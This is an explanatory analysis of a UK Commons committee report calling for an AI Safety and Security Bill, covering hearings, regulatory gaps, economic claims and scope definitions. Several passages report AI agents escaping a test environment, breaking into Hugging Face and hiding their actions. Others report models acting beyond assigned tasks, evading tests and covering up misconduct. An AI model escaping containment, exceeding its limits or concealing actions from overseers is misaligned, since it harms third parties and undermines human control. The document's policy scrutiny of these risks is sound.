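# The UK Commons committee's call for an AI Safety and Security Bill: the ten gaps and how a law could close them

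## What the committee published and the law it wants to change

*Guardrails for growth* is a report on the safety of artificial intelligence, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of eleven members of the UK House of Commons. The committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards for the most capable AI systems and asked the government for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. No text of the Bill exists yet, and the UK has no such law. The companies that build the most advanced systems voluntarily let a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), test their products, and they could stop doing so without breaking the law.

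### The committee and its report

A select committee is a small group of MPs whom the House of Commons appoints to oversee a government department. This one examines the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its chair is Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, and its other members are six Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The committee can send for documents and witnesses, question ministers in public and make recommendations. By convention, the government replies to a report within two months, so its reply to this one is due by about 18 January 2027.

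The committee cannot make law or compel a minister to introduce a bill. The government controls most of the debating time in the Commons, so a bill that ministers do not want has little chance of becoming law. The committee does have some political weight, though. Labour MPs hold seven of its eleven seats, and it could hardly have agreed the report without Labour votes, so the request to the Labour government comes at least partly from its own MPs.

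The committee was called the Business and Trade Committee until the summer, and under that name it questioned ministers on 8 July 2026 for an earlier inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Its work on AI safety began on 13 October with a hearing of former AI company staff, company representatives and officials. The members agreed their report four weeks later, on 10 November. That is quick for such a difficult subject, although they also drew on evidence from the workforce inquiry.

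*Guardrails for growth* is the first in a series of reports and deals mainly with what the government should do at home in the short and medium term. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said that it will keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work conclude, issue several narrow calls for evidence instead of one large one, and return to questions the government has left unanswered. Alongside the report, the committee invited submissions on how Britain could help bring about an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, when the country presides over the G20 group of large economies.

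The committee's eleventh report of the 2026–27 session, HC 689, is titled *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* in print. Some accounts call it "Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe".

"Growth" is in the title because the committee presents safety law as a condition of prosperity. It argues that businesses and public services will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The committee cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise UK productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. It translates this into as much as £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those sums correspond to the top of the range; the bottom would yield less than a third as much. The OECD figures do not estimate how much of the gain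 depends on a safety law.

### What the committee found missing

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is the trained software at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and "general-purpose" means that one model can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract. The committee treats this breadth as what separates frontier AI from conventional tools, which perform a single task. The term has no fixed boundary, because the models it covers change whenever a company trains a better one. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, used the phrase only for continuity with official language and called it poorly defined. This is a practical problem for drafters, since a criminal penalty or a fine cannot depend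 on a word whose meaning changes every few months.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall these copies, so it can no longer correct a fault in all of them or cut off a user, as it could if it kept the weights on its own servers. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, who increasingly release open-weight models. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, so systems from outside the UK could spread throughout the British economy. Most leading developers, whether their models are open or closed, have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the ordinary reach of British law.

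AISI is the UK's main answer to these risks so far. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release and suggest improvements to developers, but they have no regulatory powers.

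The ten gaps, in the committee's order and in plain words, are these:

1. The UK has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a statutory power, one that a company cannot lawfully refuse, to obtain access to a model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what developers claim about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on how developers train a model, contain it and use it internally before release.
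5. Developers need not produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
6. No rule obliges a company to report a dangerous incident.
7. The authorities lack powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm from AI have inadequate means of holding someone liable and obtaining redress.
10. Staff who raise the alarm have too little protection.

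Most of the gaps on the list concern developers, the companies that train models, rather than deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use them. British AI regulation focuses mainly on deployers, which is why the committee thinks new legislation is necessary and why existing regulators could not close most of these gaps through more effort alone.

Besides the Bill itself, the committee's central request is for a regulator separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute had already argued in 2024 that AISI should be established in statute and independent of ministers but should never become a regulator, because developers cooperate with it as a trusted technical body and would be warier of an enforcer. As a British precedent, the institute cited the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. However,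 a new regulator would start without the specialists AISI has spent three years recruiting, and would have to rely on AISI's findings or compete with it for staff.

One Bill may not be able to do everything the committee wants. The committee describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for people who misuse models to do harm, and international cooperation leading to a convention. The members think each has limits if the government pursues it alone, and they ask for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. A drafter would therefore need to decide early what the Bill should cover. A duty to prevent harm belongs naturally in a safety Bill, but new offences could as easily go into a criminal justice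 Bill, and diplomats would need to negotiate a convention before Parliament considered it.

### The law in autumn 2026

UK law regulates AI mainly through the people who use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan gave the government's view that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is accountable to the health regulators for it. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants answers to the financial regulator, and to the Information Commissioner for its handling of personal data.

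This approach has merit because the same model may be harmless in a bookshop and dangerous in a clinic, and the health regulator knows more about clinics than a general AI authority would. The Tony Blair Institute defended it on those grounds in September 2024 but found it badly under-equipped. Many regulators lacked the money, powers and technical knowledge they needed, and some uses of AI, including educational technology, had no regulator at all. At the time, the government had set aside £10 million to build the regulators' abilities, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade.

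More money would not fix every weakness, because some dangers arise before anyone puts a system to use. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) running on an OpenAI model escaped from their testing environment during an internal evaluation. Rough recounts that they got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took steps to hide what they had done. No customer was involved and no product was on sale, so a regulator whose authority begins when a hospital or bank starts using a system has no obvious power over such an event.

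Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also already identified problems involving deployers. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, described the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators dealing with some AI harms and no single body coordinating those regulators. It objected in particular to large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot or prevent risks.

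The main arrangement for frontier developers is voluntary cooperation with AISI. Narayan told Parliament that by April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings had led to changes before release. The committee praises this work but warns that cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before the public does, or that a company will disclose an incident. If AISI's staff judge a model unsafe and the company disagrees, the company's view prevails.

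Ministers can already make regulations on AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, without a new Act. Rough notes that these powers relate particularly to illegal AI-generated content, and that ministers had not used them by mid-October 2026. Powers with that focus would cover the training and testing of frontier models only on a broad reading. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is another possible route, and the committee has promised to assess its proposed protections against the evidence on safety testing and incident reporting.

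*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Evie Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan also claimed at Labour's autumn conference that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

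The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. Training a model on other people's work without a licence can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owners, and a developer who pays for licences or uses its own material may train whatever it likes. Copyright also depends on where the copying happens. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law is not a substitute for a safety law, because it does not cover training in California or Hangzhou or address whether a properly licensed model is dangerous.

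### How the promise of binding rules lapsed

The point-of-use policy goes back to a white paper that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in March 2023. It set out five principles for regulators to apply within their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. *AI Governance*, by the law firm Wiggin, highlighted the aim of avoiding "unnecessary blanket rules" for all AI technologies. Later that year the same government held the first global summit on AI safety and founded AISI. It recognised that the most advanced models raised problems of their own, and chose to address them through AISI and voluntary cooperation from companies.

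MPs began to doubt whether this would last. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a different body from Byrne's, finished a long inquiry into AI governance shortly before the 2024 general election. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee concluded that the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers.

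Labour's election manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Keir Starmer's government made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans. By September of that year officials were drafting a bill. According to press reports summarised by the Tony Blair Institute, the bill was meant to make the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

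Those commitments came from a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024, where 16 companies pledged to assess the risks of their frontier systems throughout the systems' life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and have a procedure ready in case a model crossed them. If the bill had become law in that form, it would have required the leading developers to assess risks, and several of the gaps on the committee's list would at least be narrower.

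The Tony Blair Institute supported legislation but warned against writing the pledges straight into an Act, because companies had worded them as voluntary undertakings and not all of them would translate easily into legal duties. Testing methods were also immature. It recommended that Parliament leave thresholds, access and test standards to expert bodies that could revise them, and that ministers take their time. It judged that the frontier systems of 2024 posed only limited risks to cyber security, biosecurity and national security, and so did not yet justify a restrictive regime. Two years later the committee concluded that frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks, which weakens the institute's case for waiting more than its case for flexible drafting.

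Starmer's government never brought the bill before Parliament. In January 2025 it launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which focused mainly on economic benefit, and AISI took its new name the same year. In April 2026, Narayan gave his written answer about the point of use in reply to a question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He described AISI's work and offered no legislation.

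Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and on his first day in office abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy and the abandoned bill. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) presented the change as a merger with the business and trade department. Rainer Kattel's *The Moving Ministry* (2026) described a more scattered arrangement, in which science and innovation went to the enlarged business department, the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and AI strategy was split off from both. Kattel complains more broadly that British prime ministers can move or close a department so easily that reform is hard to tell from churn.

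The reshuffle has mixed effects on the proposed Bill. Narayan now attends cabinet, which gives AI more standing. But he holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and Byrne's committee is formally responsible for scrutinising only the business department. A Bill needs one department to sponsor it, and it is not obvious which of the two would.

Pressure for a law grew quickly after the summer's incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in at Hugging Face, or whether he was considering statutory requirements. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed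 to address severe human rights risks* (2026). That law would be much broader than one on frontier safety and would centre on discrimination, privacy and redress. Ministers now have two parliamentary proposals that partly overlap.

The government's language shifted in response. Narayan (2026), who had dismissed the idea of a bill for its own sake, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, that "We will legislate wherever necessary." He did not commit to a bill in the part of the speech about new laws, and spoke more about the need for institutions with expertise. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, when Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers but the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports the committee's case at least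 as well as his own, because AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no law for anyone to enforce.

The committee held its hearing the next day. According to Byrne's account in the committee's notice, officials admitted there that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. Burnham has since called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government has not yet formally replied to the committee's request for a Bill.

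## Testing the case for a new law

The committee's case for a Bill draws on warnings from people who have worked inside AI companies, incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, and a forecast of economic growth. Each needs its own test, because a witness may be right that models are dangerous even if the growth forecast is irrelevant to a safety law. The proposed Bill also might not have prevented a particular incident, however serious it was.

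### The hearing of 13 October

Eleven witnesses appeared before the committee on the afternoon of 13 October 2026, in three panels that began an hour apart. The programme, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), put former company staff and researchers first, the companies second and officials last, so members could question the companies about the first panel's evidence straight away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving made up the first panel. Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. According to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026), he told the members that risk tolerance across the industry was "catastrophically high" and that companies were building more and more powerful models without knowing how to control them.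 He said he had resigned because he came to believe that OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it pursued superintelligence. He had also felt pressure to soften his public statements, and he alleged that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts.

Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance within the company to calling its technology dangerous. He left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture may have changed since.

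Former staff are good witnesses to what they saw, such as which research a company held back and what managers discouraged people from saying. Outsiders have few other ways to learn these things, especially where contract terms keep staff quiet. But Adler's direct knowledge of OpenAI was almost two years old when he spoke. Former staff can also offer only an informed opinion, not an observation, on the chance that some later system escapes control. Koopman reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is one person's estimate, relayed by a former employee of a competitor.

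More recent departures make this testimony harder to dismiss as out of date. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic around the time of the hearing, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a "marketing stunt".

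When Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee in April, she suspected that AI companies' warnings about their models were close to a marketing stunt. She accused the companies of crying wolf, and likened Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to a similar one from OpenAI in 2019. She saw some real caution in these statements and a great deal of hype. Three months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which is difficult to explain as marketing. Despite her doubts, Hall wanted more testing, because companies could release anything to the public, which amounted to an experiment that nobody could undo. She disagreed with people like Coxon mainly about time, because she thought there was enough of it to develop good measures of safety first.

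If Coxon's account is accurate, it answers the charge of insincerity, but people can sincerely believe something false. Rough, whose briefing for MPs came out the day before the hearing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament can require companies to disclose and investigate their failures without settling that dispute, but it would need much firmer evidence to ban a type of model.

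Kokotajlo (2026) had given a US Senate subcommittee a fuller version of his argument two weeks earlier, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He said the leading companies plan to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50% chance they would do so by the end of 2028. He said humans would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their own companies were doing.

He also expects faults to become harder to detect. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. For a few years researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but he believes this is ending. Models are also becoming good enough at hacking to cover up records of their own misconduct.

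If Kokotajlo is right, compulsory testing before release would become less informative at about the time a new British law came into force. He recommended much greater transparency to the senators, along with a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share. Greater transparency would fit the committee's concerns about verification and incident reporting. A limit on research computing would go well beyond those concerns, although a Bill that regulated training could in principle include one.

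The second panel consisted of Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. Three weeks earlier, the committee had published some possible questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require tests before release. Another was whether the companies accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, models that copy themselves without permission, and signs that human control may be failing.

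OpenAI and Anthropic urged the members to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wired story. Ministers can therefore no longer argue that the whole industry opposes legislation. But a company can support regulation in general and still object to each specific duty. Byrne said afterwards that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He was arguing for new rules at the time, so his account is not neutral, but it gives ministers little reason to assume that all four companies would accept compulsory testing and reporting.

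Large developers may also have commercial reasons to welcome some regulation, because they can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals cannot. Drafters should therefore look at which duties a company supports and what those duties would cost it.

Asked about rogue AI, OpenAI told members "I cannot assure the committee" and warned that more incidents might come to light (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). The warning is credible because a company gains little by volunteering it. Parliament therefore cannot assume that the public record of incidents is complete, which is a stronger argument for a reporting duty than any forecast.

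The last panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI; Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general at the business department. Byrne's account of their indecision fits Breese's report, five days earlier, that the government was struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address and how far they should go. This weakens one possible argument for delay, that ministers already have a better plan.

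On the same day, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, publicly warned about deliberate misuse of AI. He said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He was most worried that AI could help people make biological weapons, though he did not claim this had happened. The committee cites his speech as evidence of the danger.

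McCallum sees intelligence that the other witnesses do not, and he neither works for an AI company nor campaigns against one. But he mostly described interest and attempts. Constantin also cites Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who said that AI amplifies expertise but does not remove the need for it, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. She was more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups than about amateurs.

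McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI and two other agencies, to "separate the bluster from the realities". He said without it, departments might give ministers competing views. Ministers may therefore have to decide on a Bill before officials have agreed on an assessment of the threats it should address.

### The incidents behind the report

Incidents are better evidence than forecasts because they have already happened, but legislators still have to ask which rule would have changed the outcome.

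In the July break-in at Hugging Face, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an internal test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, as Onwurah wrote in her September letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

Kokotajlo told the Senate that the agents called themselves the "Swarm" and numbered about a thousand, far more than the "several" in Onwurah's letter. He said they knew that their actions fell outside their assigned tasks but carried on. They had apparently received some alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

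Kokotajlo added that there had been multiple rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents and spent six days on the company's premises. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by then and did not witness any of this, so the company's records would be better evidence, but no British authority can currently demand them.

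A law that only required safety tests before release would probably not have prevented the break-in. The agents escaped during a test, and their earlier scores suggest they might have passed another one. A duty to contain models securely during development would have applied directly. A reporting duty could have alerted the authorities to the other swarms, and a power to investigate could have given an inspector more than six days. The incident therefore supports the committee's case for internal controls and reporting more strongly than its case for requiring evidence before release. But OpenAI is an American company, so the UK's leverage over work in OpenAI's laboratories would depend largely on how much the company wants to do business in Britain.

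The committee's summary also mentions agents that have accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, but it does not name or date the events. Several known cases fit part of that description.

One of the incidents occurred during the UK government's own tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports AISI's disclosure that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations while AISI was testing their cyber abilities. The problem therefore extends beyond one developer and one company's test environment. It also complicates the call for more government testing, because if a law sent more models to AISI or a new regulator, those bodies would also need to meet strict containment standards.

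In August, 19 Democrats in the US House of Representatives called for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify about similar events, autonomous hacking incidents that originated at OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted to know what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repetition, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). Even politicians in the companies' home country evidently did not think voluntary disclosure had answered these questions.

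The phrase about government systems may refer to an older case. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for espionage against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion on its own, according to a speech of 10 December in the parliamentary record (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The targeting of government agencies does not show that the attackers got into their systems.

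If this is the case the committee meant, its summary combines two different problems. In July the agents did things nobody had asked them to do, whereas in the espionage case hostile users directed a model for their own ends. Better containment in a developer's laboratory would do little to stop a spy from using the finished product. To address that, Parliament would need to consider duties to monitor for misuse, checks on customers and criminal offences. The minister who introduces the Bill will have to name the incidents behind it, because MPs cannot otherwise judge whether its clauses address them.

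### How the £400 billion figure works

The committee's figure of £400 billion comes from the top of the OECD's range, which adds 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The British economy produces about £2.9 trillion a year, and 1.3% of that is £38 billion. Compounded over ten years, the same annual gain would make the economy 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been, and 13.8% of £2.9 trillion is £400 billion.

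The result depends heavily on which end of the range one chooses:

| Annual gain in productivity growth | Extra output in year 1 | Extra output in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (low estimate) | £12 billion | about £120 billion |
| 0.85 points (midpoint) | £25 billion | about £256 billion |
| 1.3 points (high estimate) | £38 billion | about £400 billion |

The committee describes the high estimate as up to £38 billion of additional output "each year", which is easy to misread because the gain grows by about that much every year. Output would be £38 billion higher in the first year and about £76 billion higher in the second. The £400 billion is the difference in the tenth year alone.

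The committee also simplifies the sum in two ways. It applies the percentages to today's economy, so it leaves out any growth that would have happened anyway. It also treats a rise in labour productivity, the amount people produce for a given amount of work, as an equal rise in total output. That is reasonable if people go on working as much as before. But if companies use AI to produce the same amount with fewer staff, and those staff do not find other work, productivity rises but total output does not.

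A more basic problem is that the OECD did not estimate the value of a safety law, which is the difference between growth with the law and growth without it. If a law encouraged enough extra use of AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, it would be worth about £3 billion in the first year and about £30 billion in the tenth. A law that delayed useful products and reduced growth by the same amount would cost roughly as much. The £400 billion figure is compatible with either outcome, so it shows that the stakes are high but not whether a law would raise or lower growth.

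The committee makes another economic argument that depends more directly on regulation. It believes Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others. It cites Hall, who told the April hearing that this industry would become very big and pointed to AISI and a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory as strengths to build on. A law requiring independent checks would create customers for assurance companies at home. To sell abroad, those companies would need foreign regulators and buyers to accept British tests. The committee does not estimate the size of the potential market.

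### Whether safety rules would increase the use of AI

To connect the Bill with growth, the committee needs to show that safety rules would make people trust AI more and that greater trust would lead them to use it more. Its report asserts that adoption depends on trust but cites no study at that point.

Some evidence from people who work with technology supports the idea that regulation would encourage AI adoption. BCS, the professional body for the IT industry, told the Business and Trade Committee that the people it consulted wanted effective, enforceable regulation and openness about how data is used, and that worries about privacy, data protection and reliability still influenced decisions to adopt AI. But these are opinions, and people who say they want regulation may not buy more AI once the rules are in place.

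The proposed Bill would also only partly address the worries they described. A company that hesitates to put customer records into a chatbot wants to know where the data will go and whether the answers will be correct. Rules to stop experimental agents escaping from a laboratory would not help with either question. Data protection law and the digital rights that the committee proposes as a separate approach address these concerns more directly. A frontier safety law would help most where a customer worries that the underlying model is insecure, or where a developer's safety evidence is detailed enough for the customer to use in its own checks.

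Trust is also only one of several obstacles. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) discussed it alongside outdated technology, data quality and sharing, and a shortage of digital skills. A public body that keeps its records in an obsolete system cannot make much use of AI, however safe the models are.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, made a similar point about business when giving evidence with Hall in April. He said that well-managed companies adopt the technology faster, and he wanted better training for managers and more support for smaller businesses that earlier digital technologies had left behind. BCS reported that some respondents blamed "unwarranted fears" and a lack of understanding. If they are right, practical education might raise adoption more cheaply than legislation, but it would not contain a dangerous model.

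Opponents of regulation can argue that a law would slow adoption. A developer that had to submit evidence to a British regulator might launch its product later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all, and customers might pay more. This concern is reasonable if an official must approve every model before it goes on sale. It is a weaker objection to a duty to report incidents, because reporting would not delay a launch.

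Some statistics that seem to support the objection are less relevant than they look. At the April hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Joshua Reynolds cited a 2025 government study in which one in three UK AI leaders were actively considering moving their bases overseas, mostly to the United States. But he went on to ask about large-scale funding and skills, not safety rules, and Lawrence questioned who counted as an AI leader. The figure also concerns where AI companies have their headquarters, and a hospital in Leeds can use a model from a company based anywhere.

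A Bill limited to the few developers of frontier models would impose no new paperwork on most of the businesses that the government wants to adopt AI. The objection is stronger against legislation covering the whole AI supply chain, of the kind the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September, because smaller companies would also have duties.

A better economic argument for a safety law concerns rare but severe failures. If one developer's AI agents broke into a bank or shut down a hospital, other organisations might stop using AI for a while, even from more careful suppliers. The developer at fault would bear only part of that loss, so it has less reason to prevent such a failure than the country as a whole does. Mandatory incident reports would help economists check the committee's belief that these failures damage trust, because economists could compare how much businesses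 used AI before and after each failure became public.

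## Deciding which companies, models and harms the law covers

A Bill that binds only a handful of developers must define which developers it covers and what harm it is meant to prevent. The committee puts this first among its ten gaps, and closing most of the others depends on it. An inspector cannot judge a company's safety evidence, and a court cannot punish a company for ignoring a serious risk, until someone with authority has decided what counts as serious.

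### Who sets the limits now

Developers currently decide which models and harms their safety policies cover, partly at the British government's request. Before the first AI safety summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged companies to publish their own safety policies. Twelve companies published such policies in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The update found that companies kept their commitments unevenly and that outsiders had difficulty checking whether they did.

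A typical framework names an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. The threshold does not specify whether this 15-point difference counts as "help", so the developer decides that, and then decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

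*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and too often act in their own financial interest. Even without bad faith, a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result as reassuring, and it can change a threshold that has become inconvenient.

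The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Ministers would still need the companies' knowledge, because developers wrote the first thresholds and understand their models best. Parliament could keep much of the existing thresholds' wording and have someone other than the developers judge whether a model has crossed one.

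### Which harms to count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

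A company can easily check itself against figures like these, but they leave out a great deal. The July break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Breese also mentions reports of agents from American developers attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. When the committee referred to attacks on government systems, it more likely had these in mind than the espionage case of 2025. A long run of such attacks could do serious damage without any one of them reaching either of California's figures.

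The wording around a harm threshold matters as much as the number. In June Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October the company was circulating a draft US bill with the same harm thresholds as California's, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. But the government could act only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). It would be hard to show that a risk is imminent when a model might help somebody build a weapon over many months. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic has since promised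 to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A British Bill could avoid some of this trouble by using more than one definition. A near miss that hurts nobody may be worth reporting, even though it would not justify taking a product off the market.

Other harms fit badly into a definition built on single disasters. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that affect Black and minority ethnic people most, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. These harms are already happening, and they are spread across many people and deployers. Much of the damage comes from ordinary models, which a definition of frontier AI would not cover. If ministers want one Act to deal with both kinds of harm, it will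 need two tests for who is covered.

### Four laws to borrow from

Four laws regulate frontier developers or soon will. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Adopted | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
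| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with independent audits from 2028 |

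The operations in the table, often called FLOPs, are the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion operations, and the American threshold is ten times higher.

### Compute, revenue, capability or designation

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, appeals to drafters because it is a single number that developers can estimate before training begins. This gives regulators early warning and lets companies know in advance whether the law will apply.

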